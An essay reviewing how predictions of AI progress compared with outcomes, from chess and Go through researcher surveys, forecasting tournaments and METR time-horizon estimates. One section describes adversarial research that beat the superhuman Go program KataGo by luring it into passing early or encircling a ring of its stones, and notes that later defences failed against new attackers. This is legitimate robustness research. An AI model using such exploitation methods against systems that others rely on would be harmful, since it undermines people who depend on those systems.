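In July 1997, weeks after Deep Blue's win, the New York Times published an article about Go as the next test. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, said in it that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". It took 19 years. Hut was right that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat the programs of 1997 after a few months, but he underrated how quickly programs would improve.

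Others expected machines to win at Go sooner. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, forecast in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level within ten years using Deep Blue's brute-force approach. He was right about the date but largely wrong about the method, since AlphaGo relied on learned judgment. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita predicted 2015 by extending the trend of recent results.

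Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, made the forecast that people remember. He told Wired in 2014 that it would take maybe ten years for a program to beat a top professional, and added that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, still describes the win as a decade earlier than many experts thought possible.

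Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, considered that claim cherry-picked. Nobody had polled experts properly, and besides Yamashita's extrapolation there was an estimate from the poker researcher Michael Bowling, who said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Bowling's estimate is weaker evidence than a published forecast because Brundage is recalling it from a conversation. But the main point holds, since Coulom's guess was one of several and the others were closer.

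Brundage also explains how a well-informed person could have been so wrong. The version of AlphaGo that ran on one GPU was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Adding hardware without changing the method raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Earlier Go programs had come from one or two people with modest computers, whereas DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and a huge cluster. Coulom may have judged the old conditions correctly but failed to foresee that a rich company would change them. Much the same had happened in chess, where observers waited for a new idea while most of the improvement came from greater speed.

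Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He thought, from AlphaGo's October games against Fan Hui, that it was a few levels below him and had not had enough time to improve (CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*). He added that the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. The day before the match he was less sure, because AlphaGo seemed able to "imitate human intuition a little bit" (The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016)). He lost 4–1. His view of the October games was probably sound, since Brundage places that version of AlphaGo among the weaker professionals. Lee knew the program would improve but underestimated how much it could improve in five months.

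Bae, Cha and colleagues (2017), in *Social networks and inference about unknown events*, found that ordinary Koreans whose friends mostly did not know one another predicted the first game better than those in close-knit circles. The result held up in further samples, but there was only one game to predict, so people with less connected friends may simply have been more willing to back the machine.

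| Forecast | What it said | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue won in 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy, 1968 | Program beats Levy within 10 years | Levy won in 1978 and lost in 1989 | Up to 11 years too early |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | No pure chess program will beat everyone | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Underrated narrow programs |
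| Commonest guess, 1982 | Computer chess champion around 2000 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Hut, 1997 | Go in 100 years or more | AlphaGo won in 2016 | At least 80 years too late |
| Hsu, 2007 | Go within 10 years | AlphaGo won in 2016 | Right |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Go in 2015 | AlphaGo won in 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom, 2014 | Go in about 10 years | AlphaGo won in 2016 | 8 years too late |
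| Bowling, 2015 | Go within 5 years | AlphaGo won in 2016 | Right |
| Lee Sedol, 2016 | Lee wins 5–0 or 4–1 | AlphaGo won 4–1 | Underrated the program |

Five of these ten forecasts underrated machines, three expected too much too soon and two were right. The count is very weak evidence of how often people underrate machines, because tables like this one collect famous forecasts, and forecasts usually become famous by being badly wrong. People who think AI is oversold like to quote Simon and Newell's forecast, while those who think the public underrates it like to quote Hut's. People have little reason to quote a sensible forecast that came true. *ComputerChess History*, written before Deep Blue's victory, said that beating Kasparov might take a few more years but was inevitable, and hardly anyone remembers it. Machines also don't always master games sooner than expected. Levermore (2023)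 judged that AI had advanced more slowly in games than researchers surveyed in 2016 expected.

The early predictions were too optimistic because the people building the first programs saw quick progress and expected it to continue. Later predictions that were too pessimistic came mostly from people looking at weak programs. Perhaps the failures of the 1960s led experts to add decades to any estimate, though nobody has tested that explanation.

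### Alarm, admiration and "so what?"

Much of the first reaction to Deep Blue was fear, although the usual story is that people dismissed each machine win. The columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his essay on the match *Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997). He was most impressed by the second game, which was slow and had little tactical fighting, because he thought the machine "played like a human" in it. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) sets his praise of its "nuance and subtlety" beside Wired's equally awed coverage of AlphaGo 19 years later.

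Kasparov also overestimated the machine, taking one of its moves, a sacrifice that made no sense, as a sign of unusual intelligence. Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* reports what Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, said long afterwards. The program had failed to settle on a best move, and a safeguard made it play one at random. So even the world's strongest chess player, who presumably understood the moves better than anyone else watching, was subject to the ELIZA effect.

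*Between dystopia and euphoria* sorted news items about the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches by their main theme. AI as a danger was the main theme of 22 of the 34 items about Deep Blue, compared with 20 of the 71 about AlphaGo. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening, perhaps because Go has a different place in the two cultures.

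Some of the calm in 2016 came from publicity. *Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares the stories told about the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches. It argues that DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a transparent, unhumanlike system that people could work with, whereas the Deep Blue match had been presented as a duel. *IBM's Chess Players* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008) treats the reporting of the Kasparov matches as a chance for writers to repeat old oppositions in Western culture. Newspaper stories about a match therefore reflect the sponsor's message and the writer's habits as well as what readers believed.

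*Us vs. Them* (2017) reports interviews conducted in Seoul with 22 people who followed the AlphaGo match. They spoke of the program as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human, and feared it might threaten humanity. So small a sample cannot show how common these feelings were, but *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) also mentions news reports of growing fear in South Korea. Lee Sedol took his defeat hard and retired in 2019, believing AI could not be beaten. He now warns against underestimating the technology, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*.

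Nobody seems to have interviewed the same people again years later, but Hofstadter's recorded views span 44 years. In 1979 he thought that unbeatable chess required general intelligence. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match with Kasparov, he called the win a watershed but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Some years later he said, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", in a profile quoted in Chance and Necessity's *Douglas Hofstadter's lonely quest* (2014).

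By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind again. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He now thought they might surpass it within five years, or 20, and found the prospect terrifying. He listed beating Kasparov and the Go champions among the "unreachable goals" that machines had reached, shaking his beliefs. That is hard to reconcile with what he said about Deep Blue at the time. Language models seem to have changed his mind and led him to see the earlier game results differently.

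### How chess became the test

Hofstadter's 1979 premise had a long history in the field. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes an account of the first AI researchers, who were convinced that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and thought they could isolate them in chess "as easily as anyplace else". Newborn remembers the choice of chess as less deliberate. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), he says the pioneers were looking for a difficult problem on which to study machine intelligence and "backed into chess".

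The historian Nathan Ensmenger, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2012), adds social reasons for the choice of chess. The game had prestige and clear rules, and many early programmers played it. Computer companies even treated chess skill as a sign of programming talent when hiring. Researchers liked to call chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect that geneticists breed because it is cheap and quick to study. Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess shaped AI research, as the fruit fly had shaped genetics. Tournaments rewarded programs that searched deeper, so researchers built those and learned little about how humans think.

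McCarthy, who had done as much as anyone to promote the field, agreed. He complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the century breeding racing fruit flies. He wanted tournaments to severely limit computing power, so that a program could win only by using it well.

Chess became the standard test because it was convenient and admired. Many people came to believe that playing it well required general intelligence, though nobody had shown that it did.

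### When it is fair to lower a test's value

The case for thinking less of chess after 1997 starts from three statements:

1. Anything that plays chess at champion level has general intelligence.
2. Deep Blue plays chess at champion level.
3. Deep Blue does not have general intelligence.

The three statements cannot all be true. The match established the second. Davis gives direct evidence for the third in a review written after the 1996 match, reporting that the program could not define checkmate or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. That leaves the first to be given up, and the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* gives it up when it concludes that Deep Blue showed how little intelligence grandmaster chess requires.

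This is ordinary reasoning from evidence. It becomes moving the goalposts when the only support for the third statement is that a machine won, or that somebody can explain how the machine works. Both are true whenever a machine succeeds, since engineers can always explain at least some of how it works, so no result could ever count. A critic who revises fairly names something the program cannot do but a later one might. Davis's questions meet this standard, because a program that answered them would have removed his objection. Meredith Broussard's remark that AlphaGo has no consciousness fails it, because no result in Go could have answered her.

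Skill at chess can still be a sign of ability in people even if it wasn't one in Deep Blue. A person learns chess with the same mind that learns everything else, so their skill is evidence of what that mind can do. Deep Blue's skill came from equipment that only played chess.

People who dismiss a machine's victory also seldom accept what follows from giving up the first statement. They have just learned that a task which seemed to need general intelligence can be done without it, so they should be less confident that the other tasks on their list need it, and expect narrow programs to do some of them sooner. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter*, describes recent decades as people "getting surprised, again and again" by how much AI can do without being generally intelligent. Anyone surprised that way twice didn't adjust their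 expectations enough the first time. By this standard Hofstadter was right to stop treating chess as a sign of thought in 1996, but by his own account he still expected machines to need centuries for the rest.

Go provides a cleaner test than chess because people chose it as a test in advance. After Deep Blue won at chess, critics said that its designers had tailored it to one narrow problem and that Go would be a better test. The computer scientist Danny Hillis said that chess had been the fruit fly for studying logic and that Go might be the fruit fly for studying intuition. ChessBase's *Forget chess*, which reported his remark in 2002, doubted this and expected "a number-crunching brute force solution" to come first.

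Anyone who agreed with Hillis in 2002 had two honest choices in 2016. They could accept that AlphaGo had something that functioned as intuition, at least in Go, or they could decide that Go had never required intuition, in which case they should have doubted their sense of which other jobs require it. The criterion rules out calling the program mere statistics and leaving every other expectation unchanged.

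### Moravec's paradox

People's sense of which tasks require intelligence is unreliable, for a reason the roboticist Hans Moravec gave in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

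His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large, efficient parts of the brain for it. These work so well that people do not notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and the brain does it slowly and badly, so it feels hard. People then wrongly judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels. They see chess as the highest form of thought because humans are poorly equipped for it, and they overlook the difficulty of picking up a chess piece.

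The paradox explains errors in both directions. Simon and Newell saw programs prove theorems, which is hard for people, and assumed that easier-seeming abilities would soon follow. Hofstadter assumed that a machine that could do something so hard for people must already have the easier abilities. The paradox may also help explain why Go took longer than chess. Playing Go well depends more on seeing at a glance which shapes are good, and computers were poor at that kind of perception until neural networks improved in the 2010s.

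Moravec's paradox is less reliable as a general law. Nobody arrived at it by sampling tasks and measuring how hard each was for people and for machines. People remember the striking mismatches, and nobody writes about tasks that are easy for both, such as adding small numbers, or hard for both, such as forecasting the weather a month ahead. The paradox also describes what was difficult in 1988. Although humanoid robots still fall over, a table-tennis robot that beats professionals sees better and reacts faster than the paradox would suggest.

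### The trick that beats Go programs

For some years after AlphaGo, it seemed that no human would ever again win an even game against a top Go program. Late in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, a freely available program that learned by self-play and was far stronger than any professional.

The team trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by playing it against a copy that did not learn from its defeats. The attacker could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Its first successful trick was to make KataGo pass too soon, so that the game ended while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality. The second trick wins through ordinary play. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of its stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger many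 moves ahead, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer prevent the capture of the whole ring.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an attacking program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games himself, without a computer's help during play. The method also worked against other leading Go programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo's training.

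KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network with a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Three more years of superhuman results would not have revealed the flaw, because ordinary opponents never steer the game towards it.

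Davis had praised the skill that Pelrine used. He wrote that Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis thought this proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the power of abstraction. That argument looked weak after Deep Blue won a year later, but Pelrine's games make it more plausible. KataGo had played millions of games without learning, or at least reliably applying, the simple idea that a surrounded ring of stones can die.

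The Go programs were still superhuman against professionals who play in the normal way. They beat all of them, and in years of trying, professionals had not found the weakness. A machine found it, using heavy computation and access to KataGo's network, and a human then copied the machine's method. A claim that a program is superhuman should therefore specify the opponents. KataGo is far better than the best human who doesn't know about the weakness, but worse than a well-prepared amateur who does. Anyone who relies on a program that others have a reason to attack needs to know how it performs against opponents who know its weaknesses, as well as against those who don't.

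The flaw also gives dismissive critics a better argument than "it's only statistics", with the kind of evidence that a fair revision needs. They can point to a position and say that the program doesn't understand it, and anyone can check.

### What a narrow win can signal

A program that can do only one thing may still be a sign of fast progress elsewhere if its method is general. Deep Blue relied on custom chips and on chess knowledge that experts had helped write into it, so a team that wanted to do something else would have had to start almost from the beginning. AlphaGo got most of its skill by learning from examples and practice, a method that could be used for other tasks. Calling both victories brute force hides this difference.

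Before drawing conclusions about AI in general from AlphaGo, Brundage wanted to allow for its hardware, the human games it had learned from and the effort of a large expert team. Parts of the program also contained hand-written knowledge of Go. Still, he took AlphaGo as evidence that the methods would keep improving with more computing power, and that human ability was not a natural stopping point. He had seen the same in Atari video games, where programs were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before their average scores rose to about six times the human score.

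Brundage also said in advance what would change his mind. He said people should raise their estimate of how general the methods were if self-play alone proved sufficient, or if the same kind of networks reached superhuman strength in other games. Both happened within two years, with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Few commentators in 2016 said what would change their minds. Because Brundage did, his caution was useful, since readers could see when to abandon it.

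Hassabis claims much more. On the tenth anniversary of the match, he wrote that AlphaGo had shown that DeepMind had the techniques to start on real scientific problems. He has an interest in saying so as the company's head, and the evidence is mixed. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won him a share of a Nobel Prize, but it works quite differently from AlphaGo, so its success is better evidence of the laboratory's ability than of the method's. A better example is AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's way of learning to mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker can determine whether each attempt succeeded, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero. The victory at Go was always weaker evidence of future progress on tasks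 where success can't be judged so clearly.

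## Forecasts of AI progress scored against what happened

Since 2016, several groups have asked many people the same questions about AI, recorded all the answers and waited for the results. These forecasts are better evidence of how often people underrate the pace of progress than the famous ones about chess and Go.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would reach a list of milestones. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The researchers surveyed expected progress in language and mathematics to take longer than it did. They gave even odds that a program could write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but chatbots could do that about three years earlier. They expected a program to win the Putnam, a very hard mathematics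 competition for undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 points out of 120 on the previous year's exam.

The forecasters did better on games, though they sometimes expected too much. They thought a program would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020, and Pluribus beat elite professionals in 2019. They expected a program to beat the best StarCraft II players by about 2022, but AlphaStar ranked below the very best.

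Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The combined forecast in 2022 gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, although it had moved by only one year in the six years before 2022. Nobody can score this forecast yet, but a jump of 13 years suggests that the 2022 estimate left out something important.

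Forecasts for individual milestones moved less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the predicted date became one year earlier on average. Of the 18 tasks that had been on the 2016 list, 15 had later dates than they did then. Some of these shifts were automatic, because a predicted date has to move later if it passes without success.

The wording of the questions changed the forecasts more than any of these revisions did. In 2023, half the researchers were asked in what year the chance of machines beating people at every task would reach a given level, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half were asked how likely this was by a given year, and their answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. A claim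 that researchers expect human-level AI in a certain year therefore means little without the question they were asked.

Mathematics provides a clearer test, because a problem is either solved or not. The December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast. It proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

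### Two contests on benchmarks

In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best program then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). They had not expected a score that high until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised by their optimism.

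They also guessed too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, forecasting 57.1 per cent when the actual score was 67.5. They were about right on video recognition, and too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering, expecting 70.4 per cent against an actual 66.6. So they underrated progress in language models, but the contest doesn't show that they underrated machine learning in general.

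The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered more subjects. Its 169 participants were experts in those subjects and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to the results that AI went on to achieve.

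| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. Still, it was a bigger surprise for the superforecasters, whose skill had been tested mostly on world events.

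The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a simple rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as either. The Institute also found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risks.

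### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already believed in rapid progress made much better one-year forecasts. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of its organiser, AI Digest. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers in Grace's surveys.

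| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
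| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark forecasts were mostly close. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but generous for OSWorld, whose final score rose from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after Epoch AI wrote its analysis. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-Bench, with many noting that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and they expected far more public concern than there was. Their largest error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. This was partly because the baseline was four months out of date, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, when many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

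*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, predicted even more progress. It describes how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted for 13 months after publication would happen after 20. By July 2026 the estimate had risen to about 75 per cent. The scenario's predictions were too high for SWE-Bench scores and company valuations, and slightly too low for OpenAI's revenue.

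The grade also depends on when it is given. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, based on an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. That estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors are also grading their own work, though they published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

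### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 because one-off surveys can't show whether forecasters learn from their mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public on what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. The experts are computer scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. A group of superforecasters answers the same questions. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts the public sample at around 1,400 and describes its members as especially engaged, so they may follow AI more closely than most people do.

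For most questions, panelists forecast a number on a given date or the date of an event, assign probabilities to a range of answers, and give their reasons. For example, assuming AI would become better than nearly all professionals at desk work sometime this century, the median expert's central estimate was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The Institute takes the median for each group, compares it with the outcome when the date arrives, and repeats some questions to see whether opinions have changed.

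Ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 had risen somewhat by the survey's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new answers from people who had given ratings nine months earlier, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

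The public also expects slower progress in AI capabilities than experts do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), public and expert forecasts of capabilities matched in only 9 per cent of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. The gap between individuals was smaller, with an expert only 16 per cent more likely than a member of the public to predict the faster progress.

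The largest gap was on FrontierMath, where experts expected a score 25 percentage points higher than the public did by 2030. Experts also thought AI would assist with 18 per cent of American work hours by then, against the public's 10 per cent. (The report's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80 per cent, which conflicts with its own text and with Wladawsky-Berger.)

Both groups of forecasters were wrong about hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out under the post that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Todd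 gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53 per cent.

The public came closer than the experts on one question, giving AI a higher chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. AI had solved two by the end of November 2026. The public's better forecast may have had little to do with insight into AI. Experts were more likely to know that mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, which is a reason to give a low probability. That knowledge misled them, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

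LEAP's most widely quoted result turned out to be misleading. In its first wave, panelists chose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. The Institute announced that the average expert gave that scenario a 23 per cent chance.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The lack of a slower option might pull every answer upwards. One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still pick "slow", and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had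 already happened.

The other objection was that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, expecting 23 per cent of panelists to choose a scenario is different from giving it a 23 per cent chance. The Institute accepted this and corrected the report in December to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to pick the rapid scenario. The error does not affect the forecasts of scores and dates.

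### What a time horizon measures

Several of the most important LEAP questions concern METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures task difficulty, not the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team first pays professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model try every task about six times and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

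p = 1/(1 + (L/T50)^b)

where p is the chance of success, L is the length of the task for a person, T50 is the 50 per cent horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals T50, p is ½. Setting p to 0.8 and rearranging gives the 80 per cent horizon:

T80 = T50/4^(1/b)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The ratio is about 5.5, which makes b about 0.8. If the same curve held up to 99 per cent, GPT-5 would succeed that reliably only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

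A model with a horizon of eight hours is still far from being able to do an employee's daily work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The people timed on them are like new hires who don't know the project, so they need longer than an experienced colleague would.

### Has AI passed the eight-hour mark?

In spring 2026 LEAP asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups' median forecasts for the longest tasks a model could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

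That is the last 80 per cent measurement on METR's time-horizon page, and it is well short of eight hours. Whether a later model has passed the mark has to be estimated. If a horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown from T0 to

T = T0 × 2^(t/d)

Turned round, the time needed to reach T is d × log₂(T/T0). From 3.1 hours to eight is a factor of 2.58, or 1.37 doublings. The answer then depends on the doubling time:

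| Doubling time | Basis | 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's estimate in November 2026 | Early October 2026 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 | Late October 2026 |
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to early 2025 | Late February 2027 |

The estimates come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). They are mainly estimates of 50 per cent horizons, which are reasonable to use here because METR reports very similar trends at 80 per cent.

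A second method gives a lower estimate of the 80 per cent horizon, about five hours. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach 50 per cent horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was 5.5 times its 80 per cent horizon. If the 80 per cent horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in early February 2027. However, the ratio may have changed since GPT-5, and the two estimates use different tasks. AI may therefore have passed the eight-hour mark in October 2026 or may still be a few months short of it.

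Either way, the LEAP forecasts look too slow. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, which had to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours. If the predicted years mean year-end, the forecasts imply a doubling every 13 months for the superforecasters, 23 months for the experts and nearly five years for the public. Even on the older, slower trend, the record doubled every seven months.

The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected the horizon to more than double by the end of 2026, then take about four years to more than double again. Some may have had reasons to expect a sudden slowdown. Others probably gave a number that felt right without calculating it, which is a common mistake when people forecast steady doubling.

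Extrapolating the trend can also mislead, because some of the earlier doublings of the time horizon required less improvement in AI than later ones. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Above half an hour, however, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the formula assumes, and the horizon has continued to grow quickly there.

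Exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is enough on its own to put the best model above or below eight hours.

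Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how easily one measurement can mislead. In January 2026 Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Soon afterwards METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous record, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. That measurement convinced Cotra that the forecast was much too conservative, as explained in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure was 27 hours, so the January forecast now looks very good.

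### Which forecasters were furthest out

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared how well the main groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders said would take six months generally took six to 18 months.

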